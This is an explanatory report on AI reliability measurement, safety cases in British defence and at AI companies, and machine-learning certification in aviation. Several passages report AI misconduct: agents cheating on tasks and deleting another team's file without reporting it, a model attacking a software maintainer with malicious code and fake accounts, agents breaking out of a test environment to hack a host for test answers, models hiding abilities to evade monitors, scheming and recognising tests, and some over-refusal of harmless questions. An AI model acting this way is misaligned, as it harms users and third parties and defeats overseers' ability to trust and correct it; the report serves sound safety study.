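Developers cannot test every setting either, so they rely on models that behave well in tests also behaving well elsewhere. On 9 September OpenAI revised its account of Astra's alignment to identify which tests it had built after training the model. These later tests serve the same purpose as the independent test set in the Pentagon's manual. OpenAI still cautioned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

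*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments on which kinds of training carry over to different situations. The experiments tested older Claude models by putting them in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on this test to about zero, although giving advice is quite a different task. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits. A buyer who saw only the test scores could not have told whether a model's behaviour had also improved outside the test.

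The successes may not be typical. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That July, the UK AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though the institute reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, even though it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately.

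Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Mowshowitz reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and he expects that later versions will always recognise them. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, thousands of trials without a failure may show only how it behaves during tests.

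## How consistently current AI models perform

An air force that wants a model to read its maintenance logs needs the same answer when someone submits the same log twice. System cards contain little about this, but outside researchers have begun to measure it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all of whom work at Google, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, six times each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer four closely related questions correctly on all four tries at each, the same five averaged 86%.

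### How Google chose the questions

The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong. In May and June 2026, they tried each candidate question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one model made a mistake. Reviewers also had to find the question simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one model had to get each variant of a question wrong as well. Four people then answered each original question, and the researchers kept only those that at least three people got right. An audit for ambiguity and other flaws removed almost half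 of the remaining families, each made up of an original question and its variants.

This selection lowers the models' scores. Most everyday questions would not have passed the first filter, so a model that fails 2% of these questions probably fails far less often in ordinary use. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team finished collecting questions, so the team did not pick questions to defeat those 16 in particular, though those models may share weaknesses with their predecessors.

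The selection also raises the human score, from 80% on the candidate questions to 91% on the original questions that were kept. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still scored higher on a single try than these people, who had no calculators. Nobody tested whether a person could answer a whole family of questions correctly four times in a row, so the benchmark does not show that models are less consistent than people.

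Another set of easy questions can produce a very different score. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of visual tasks such as counting tangled loops, three people averaged 96%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%.

The table gives results for five of Google's 18 models.

| Model | One try | Same question, right four times running | Whole family, right on all 16 tries |
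|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. The researchers counted refusals as failures, as a buyer would. Without the refusals, Opus 5.5's score for whole families would have been 67.4%.

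### The arithmetic of repeated tries

The rule behind zero-failure tests, Rⁿ, also applies to a model's everyday work. If tries are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time will get five in a row right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). An agent that completes each step of a job correctly 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To raise that to 90%, it could make only about one error in 950 steps.

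An AI model's errors are correlated across repeated attempts at the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, so if its errors had been independent, it would have answered the same question correctly four times in a row in 91.5% of cases (0.978⁴). It actually did so in 97.5% of cases, because it mostly failed the same questions each time. Its chance of getting at least one right answer in four tries was 97.9%, barely higher than for a single try. It therefore failed about 2% of the questions, or 11 of the 544, practically every time.

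Correlated errors make long clean runs more likely, but they make backups much less useful. Suppose two models are both right 98% of the time, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other always fails the same two questions in every hundred. If a user asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, the first model will be wrong on about one question in 13,000, while the second will still be wrong on one in 50. Astra's results are close to the second model's pattern. If its errors had been independent, all four tries would have failed on about one question in four million, but they failed on about one in 48.

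The same problem affects any safety argument that relies on a second system to catch the errors of the first:

**P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(checker misses, given that the model missed)**

Suppose a model and its checker each miss one hazard in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 10,000. But if the checker misses 60% of the hazards that the model misses, both miss six in 1,000. Multiplying the two error rates would then underestimate the risk by a factor of 60.

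A checking model from another company may make the same errors as the model it checks. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though the models made few errors on the other three. Changing the question may help more, because a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its variants. A user who doubts a model's reading of a photograph would therefore probably learn more by submitting a second photograph from another angle than by resubmitting the first.

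### Longer pieces of work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met that standard on any task in November. Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness when a model has to check its own work.

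According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, an October round of testing used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes each score as the share of items a model's work satisfied on a rubric, which lists what good work should contain. A model can therefore score 82% without producing any work that Epoch would accept from an employee.

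METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its tasks are mostly in software and research engineering. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate. In February 2026 the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

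A buyer will usually want better than 80%. METR's curve is logistic, so the odds of success fall by a fixed proportion each time the task length doubles. The two published points then determine the rest:

| Success rate | Task length for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 90% | about 14 minutes |
| 99% | about 9 seconds |

The last two rows extend the curve beyond the published estimates, and the last is hardly credible as a measurement, since a few faulty tasks would distort it. But the table shows that a 50% horizon is of little use to someone who needs a 99% success rate. The horizon also doesn't distinguish a model that always completes the same half of the tasks from one that completes each task half the time, and a backup would help only with the second.

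Much stronger models have appeared since February. METR (2026) acknowledges that relatively few of its current tasks are too hard for the latest models, and it is working on harder ones. Its estimates for the best models will be rough until those tasks are ready.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also appear to succeed when it has failed. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

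GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because these rates are averages across 25 scenarios, Astra's 0.8% could mean a small risk in every scenario, or a 20% risk in one and none in the other 24.

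A buyer would see the deleted file as a reliability failure because the agent did not do the job properly. It is worse than an open failure because the buyer's records may count it as a success. Developers would treat it as a safety failure, since the agent crossed a boundary to reach its goal and might do so when more is at stake. Cawley (2026) states that concern in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and there is some evidence for it. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

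Cheating also spreads between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents, in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that runs many agents together therefore cannot treat their failures as independent, even if each agent rarely cheats when it works alone.

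Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. The Decoder reports that every frontier model tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. AISI uses an AI monitor to detect cheating and treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

### Separate measures for reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single success rate leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. It takes four properties from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields and proposes twelve ways to measure them.

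| Property | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, similar steps and similar cost on each run | Repeat each task and compare the outcomes |
| Robustness | Performance when a tool fails or a user rewords the request | Accuracy under disturbance, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Check that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time |
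| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how bad the result is | 1 − (rate of violations × average severity) |

These measures are separate from accuracy, so they can be misleading on their own. If an agent completes a task with probability p, its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.

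The safety score's weakness is that it counts a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one, with weights of 1 and 0.25. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. If the severe violation is deleting a customer database, few buyers would consider the two agents equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averages hide rare disasters, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate constraint. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

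Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. METR's figures show a smaller gap. METR estimates the length of tasks, measured by how long they take human experts, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6, that length grew roughly 200-fold at 50% success, from about four minutes, and about 100-fold at 80% success, from 37 seconds.

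Google's newer results show consistency catching up, at least on short questions. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, released about eleven weeks later, the error rate on a single try fell from 3.2% to 2.2%, while the failure rate on whole families fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7.6%. Rabanser and colleagues studied agents doing longer tasks, so both findings can be right. Still, the lag they found in February may no longer exist for the best models.

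### Rare inputs, attackers and users

A perfect score on a benchmark does not rule out rare failures. Suppose a model correctly answered 544 questions drawn at random from its real work. A tester could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below about one in 180. A situation that arises once in 10,000 cases would have a 95% chance of not appearing among the 544. Asking each question six times would add little information, because the model tends to fail the same questions each time. Google's questions are not a random sample of anyone's work, so a perfect score on them would not support even this bound.

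An average failure rate is also a poor guide to what happens under attack, because a safeguard that stops most people can still fail repeatedly against a skilled attacker. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past models' safeguards, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 of the participants, about one in four, had any success, but they averaged 133 successes each.

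In Google's test, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 7% for OpenAI's. Such a warning might prompt a mechanic to inspect the aircraft and catch the error. But Kelly and colleagues did not record how often the models expressed doubt about correct answers, and people tire of false alarms. Operational testing would let testers count the errors that neither the model nor the mechanic catches.

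## Safety cases in British defence and at AI companies

To decide whether to use a model, an official needs to know its failure rate, why that rate is low enough for the job, and what will happen when the model fails. British engineers set out this explanation in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The Ministry of Defence expects such arguments for safety-related AI. AI companies have adapted the idea to frontier models, though some safety engineers think the companies have left out much of the method.

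### Claim, argument and evidence

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Safety cases have since spread to offshore energy, healthcare and high-rise buildings. In a safety case, the operator argues that its plant meets a goal the regulator has set. Under fixed rules, the regulator might instead specify the thickness of the reactor's walls. Goals suit new technology better, because nobody yet knows which rules to write, but safety then depends on how hard the regulator questions the argument.

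*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a trusted fact such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. The case also needs a context. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a paper about an AI model of British airspace, describes this as what the system is, who will use it and where. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

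Suppose the British Army wants a model to plan routes for its supply lorries. The top claim in the safety case might be that the planner is acceptably safe for lorries of up to 30 tonnes, on British public roads in peacetime, with a trained driver in each. Three sub-claims would support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The planner almost never chooses a bridge too weak for the lorry | 3,000 test routes, typical of the army's journeys, without such a mistake |
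| In other respects, its routes are no more dangerous than those of the human planners it replaces | Assessors compared 500 pairs of routes without knowing who had planned which |
| Drivers refuse most of the dangerous routes that remain | In a trial, drivers refused 57 of 60 routes in which testers had hidden a hazard |

The argument is that a bad route hurts somebody only if the planner produces it and the driver accepts it. The 3,000 clean routes give 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of the planner's routes cross a weak bridge. If drivers miss one bad route in 20, a lorry should reach a weak bridge on fewer than about one journey in 20,000.

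The testers identified weak bridges from the army's map of weight limits, which is updated once a year. The planner uses the same map. If a flood had weakened a bridge since the last update, the planner would still choose it, the testers would mark the route as correct, and the driver would see a road sign with the old limit. Engineers call a doubt like this a defeater, and nothing in the safety case resolves it. The team making the case could add flood reports to the map or narrow the claim to exclude recently flooded areas. Otherwise, the team must tell the official who accepts the risk that the doubt remains.

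### Nimrod, and what a written argument can hide

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry. His Nimrod Review, published in October 2009, concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe.

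The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. It should have identified this danger, but BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards on its list open. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and that they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

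Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents like this. The danger is greatest when the people who write the case also want the system approved, because they will look harder for supporting evidence than for reasons the case might be wrong. Nancy Leveson has long criticised safety cases for inviting this confirmation bias. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar worry about frontier models and would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence. One remedy is to hire someone to attack the case, who would probably have asked about the army's map early on.

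Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. The ministry reviewed the idea and rejected it, according to Feakins and colleagues.

Another old difficulty is how confident anyone should be in the conclusion. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops with people involved in certification, found no agreed criteria for accepting a case. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same document. Numbers might help, and the basic rule is simple:

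**P(all sub-claims are true) ≥ 1 − (the sum of the doubts about each)**

If an assessor thinks each of the three sub-claims about the lorries is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all three are true is at least 85%. With 20 sub-claims at 95%, that minimum falls to zero. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is about 36%. Yet few engineers would conclude that a system with 20 well-supported sub-claims is probably unsafe. The 95% is a guess about the quality of an argument, not an observed frequency, and multiplying guesses makes them look more exact than they are. The calculation also leaves out doubts that nobody has thought of, such as the flooded bridge.

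### The British rules for military AI

The Ministry of Defence set out five principles for AI in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The reliability principle requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The detailed rules are in the ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936.

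A system is reliable if its behaviour achieves the intended outcomes "within acceptable performance criteria", even if nobody can predict every output. It is robust if it responds appropriately to inputs it was not designed for. A lorry planner that declines to plan a route through an area it has no data on is robust in the British sense. The refusal might count against it under the White House memorandum NSPM-11, whose standard is a maintained level of performance. "Secure" covers accidental data loss, attacks, and weaknesses that arise when the AI connects to other systems.

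JSP 936 requires each team to define performance targets for its system's domain of use and to demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. It sets no single failure rate for all systems. If the AI replaces people or older software, the team must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. If they are, the team may argue that the AI is at least as good overall as what it replaces. In one of the ministry's examples, AI plans routes, and the risk should be no greater than when people planned them. This comparison gives testers a usable benchmark only if somebody has measured how often the human planners made mistakes. It also allows a poor human record to become the standard for the AI.

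The rules spread the burden of argument across several parties.

| Who | What they must show | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | That it has suitable people and processes, and evidence to support confidence in the safety argument | The ministry team buying the system |
| Project team | That the AI performs across its domain of use, and what new hazards it brings | The official who owns the risk |
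| Executive board of each service or agency | That the organisation follows the AI principles, with evidence an auditor could check | The second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, every year |

Teams also rate each use for ethical risk, by impact and likelihood. The second permanent secretary, or exceptionally a minister, must approve any use rated severe or critical. A defence-wide committee considers major risks, and individual organisations can approve the rest. Like the Pentagon's system safety standard, this sends the largest risks to the most senior people. But the rating applies to the risk that remains when safeguards work as intended, so a team that overestimates its safeguards will send the decision to someone too junior.

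The Pentagon's operational testers reach a verdict after a trial, for example that a drone is effective but unsuitable. A British team instead presents an argument that uses the trial as one piece of evidence. The team can include information that no trial would show, such as how the designers chose the data, and must state where the claim stops applying. An advantage of the American approach is that testers can report a failure however persuasive the contractor's reasoning is.

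The American and British approaches overlap in practice. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 calls for a rationale as well as data, and Britain's JSP 936 requires a separate dataset for an independent team to verify the model. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that American programmes write an assurance plan covering a system's whole life, which would bring the two approaches even closer.

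JSP 936 also covers large language models, which the Pentagon's manual leaves for later. It exempts common office tools if the risk from their output is low. A contractor that built a planning tool on Claude or GPT would have to give "compelling arguments" that the bought-in model does not undermine confidence in the result. It could test the model but could not inspect the training data or the developer's processes. The 2022 workshop report suggests that the supplier, manufacturer and operator write one case in modules, so that a supplier can keep the contents of its own module confidential. The ministry would then have to trust a sub-claim without seeing the evidence for it, or send an assessor who could see that evidence.

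### How the British rules have worked so far

Most public evidence about how JSP 936 is used comes from the Ministry of Defence. Each of 17 defence organisations has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, and the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the officers' first annual statements. It says the work is at "a formative stage" and names the shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem. It also concludes that governance matches the amount of AI each organisation uses, but readers cannot check this because the summary contains no failure rates or safety case for any particular system. The ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) show that its ethics panel was still commenting on proposed case studies two months later.

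Outside reviewers see a gap between the policy, JSP 936, and the tools for applying it. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the policy's text and identified eight areas of difficulty, including what counts as adequate evidence and argument. They did not test the policy on a system.

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) says that contracts do not yet set specific terms for the duty to keep checking a model after changes. Since April 2026 the ministry has had a three-month fast-track process for buying software and AI, whereas large contracts used to take an average of six and a half years. It has also launched the AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions and under attack. CSIS wants the arena to become permanent, with a set process for using its results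 in later monitoring. Otherwise, a safety case could rest on a test of a model that has since changed.

The ministry also has incomplete knowledge of its own AI use. JSP 936 requires documents within its scope to state whether AI helped produce them. But Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, based on a freedom of information request, that the ministry keeps no central track of AI use in these documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output.

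Britain also depends on American suppliers. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes anxiety in Westminster about a foreign "kill switch" and calls for mandatory testing. Under JSP 936, teams are to assess whether foreign export controls could stop them from operating or modifying their AI. The US government used such controls against Anthropic in June 2026, which made the concern more concrete.

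### From nuclear plants to frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority in 2024. Its researchers have since published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and a sketch of an argument that a model that might misbehave can be controlled. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks, and in 2024 Anthropic published sketches of parts of a safety case for more dangerous models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* resembles a safety case in form, with eight claims about misalignment.

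The simplest argument is that a model cannot cause the harm, and developers support it with worst-case tests. The argument could fail if a model hides its abilities, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI told it to evade its monitors.

An inability argument also stops holding as models improve. OpenAI can no longer make one about Astra and cyberattacks, while Anthropic still makes a tentative one about Mythos 5.1 and new biological and chemical weapons. Developers then have to argue that safeguards will stop the harm, or that the model will not attempt it.

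An argument from safeguards needs evidence that filters and monitors work even when a user, or the model itself, tries to get around them. A claim that a model *will not* do something is harder to support, because it covers every situation the model might meet, including those where it detects no monitoring. A clean test record is weak evidence if the model can recognise tests. A model is said to scheme when it covertly pursues its own aims. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If a model still schemed independently in 1% of its tasks, it would have an even chance of doing so at least once in 69 tasks.

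None of these arguments would satisfy the British Army that a model can safely choose routes for its lorries, because a model that cannot design a pathogen and has no hidden aims may still choose the flooded bridge.

### The safety engineers' criticism

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that research on safety cases for frontier models relies on the method's prestige without adopting enough of its substance. They point out that the reason for using the method is its record in industries like nuclear power. If AI researchers do not carry over the techniques behind that record, it is no longer a reason to trust their safety cases.

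Their main complaint is that much of the AI research starts too late, by testing whether a finished model is safe to release. In aviation, by contrast, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument. A safety case should begin before development and continue until the system is retired. For a frontier model, it would cover the choice of training data and whether to adopt an architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

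They also find the range of hazards too narrow. One influential framework defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, a well-known hazard, becomes relevant only when it could cause that much damage. An engineer would record it at once, try to eliminate it, reduce whatever risk remained and have a named person accept the rest. They illustrate the process with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons:

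1. The training data contain relevant knowledge, which the developer cannot remove completely because there are too many data.
2. The developer trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but some still get through.
3. Further training, in which the model reasons about safety rules, reduces the remaining risk.
4. The responsible person decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users.

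They also find more technical mistakes. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. A reader can see that the model failed certain tests but not why those tests cover every new kind of attack.

The criticism applies more to the research papers than to companies' current practices. OpenAI, for example, already requires safeguards during development for its most capable models. But its threshold for severe harm leaves out single deaths. The York engineers' own example has a similar limit, because its top claim is that the system does not lead to "catastrophic impact".

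Existential risk is a problem for both groups because, if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite. Feakins and colleagues propose using the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop adding safeguards when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so somebody still has to decide how much a small reduction in the risk is worth.

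### Safety cases for models that change

Lee and colleagues, writing two months before the York paper appeared, accept that the traditional method needs changing and try to rebuild it for AI. They give three reasons why it does not fit:

- Developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training, so they cannot list them all in a specification beforehand.
- Many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. Evaluators often have to ask whether the AI is worse than the people or software it replaces, which may never have had a formal safety assessment.
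- The owner of an application may not control the model inside it, because the supplier can change the model without notice.

They propose a library of reusable parts for safety cases. They sort arguments into five types, including comparisons with an existing system and arguments about cause, and evidence into seven families, including experiments, mathematical proof and records of real use. Templates show how to combine these for recurring problems, such as evaluating a model when there is no right answer to check against, or approving an update. Their example is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, where experts may reasonably disagree about which bid is best. A shared vocabulary would make cases easier to compare, which should help auditors reach the same verdict. It could also make paper safety easier to produce, because an author can fill in a template without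 looking for the defeater that matters.

Lee and colleagues also want software to connect each claim to current test results and update the case whenever the model changes. Regulators or accredited assessors would check the case, and a registry would keep every approved version. After an update to the army's planner, a computer could rerun the 3,000 test routes overnight. Repeating the trial with drivers would take much longer, and the new version might make different mistakes, which drivers might be worse at noticing. An automatically updated case could therefore include new test results for the planner but still rely on the old trial for evidence that drivers catch its errors.

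## Certifying machine learning in civil aircraft

The British rules for military AI let each project team define how often its system may fail. For large passenger aircraft, regulators fix the permitted failure rates in advance, according to how much harm each failure would do. The reliability requirement therefore follows from a hazard analysis. Regulators have long applied this method to hardware and hand-written software. They are now extending it to machine-learning models, but so far only for functions whose failure would do limited harm.

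### From the hazard to the failure rate

Engineers list the ways an aircraft's systems could fail and rank each failure by its effect. The last column of the table gives the amount of failure-free flying needed to demonstrate each failure rate with 95% confidence, calculated with the zero-failure formula.

| Rank | Effect | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level | Failure-free hours needed |
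|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a badly overloaded crew | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |

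Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from accident records. Aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures had caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators required new designs to do no worse, which allowed one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They then guessed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight hours.

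A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to log three billion hours. For hardware, engineers calculate the failure rate instead. If two computers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation does not work for software, because two copies of a program share the same mistakes. Regulators therefore ask for more careful development where a mistake would do more harm, rather than for a software failure rate. The usual software standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for level A, the strictest, and 26 for level D. The safety record of passenger aircraft suggests that this approach works, though nobody can show that a particular program meets the target of one failure in a billion hours.

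The method also depends on ranking the hazards correctly. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had ranked an unwanted activation of MCAS, the software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, as only "major". Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem, but the crews in both crashes could not, and 346 people died.

### Why DO-178C does not fit learned models

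Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. If a warning must sound below 500 feet, an inspector can find the line that compares the height with 500, and the tests at 499 and 501. Testers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If no test runs the code that handles a broken altimeter, they can see from the coverage figure that some code is untested.

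In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explain why both checks don't work for neural networks. Nobody can trace a requirement to a particular parameter of a network. Coverage is trivial to achieve because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%. A network that finds runways could reach full coverage on one sunny photograph, and its developers would still not know what it does in fog.

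The main obstacle to certifying a neural network is knowing what it will do with images nobody has tried, rather than randomness. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European standards group, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, but Bezzecchi and colleagues reply that the outputs of these models are neither random nor unpredictable. A fixed network on a fixed computer can give the same output for the same image every time.

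### The rules under construction

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules first, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is learning from individual projects. In non-binding guidance from March 2024, EASA said it would not initially accept learned components at level A or B. It cited limited experience and the lack of accepted methods for showing compliance at those levels.

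EASA's first formal proposal followed in November 2025 and is intended to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present.

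Certification traditionally gives a system no credit for the accidents it prevents. The June draft would change this. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft's opening chapters, describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step if a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. The proposal is sensible in principle, since refusing a useful warning system also leads to deaths, but a developer would need good evidence that the system prevents accidents that would otherwise happen.

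The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* keeps existing methods wherever they work and starts with models that stop learning before they enter service, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. An early test case was a small network from Collins, where one of the three engineers works. The network suggests efficient cruising altitudes, and it needed only level D because the pilot decides whether to follow them. Collins described the network's domain of use, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance.

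A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International is writing a standard (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States) that European and American regulators could both accept. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), report about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft and a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE lists the standard as a draft, with a later target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover systems only up to level C, and only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It will leave out cybersecurity and human factors.

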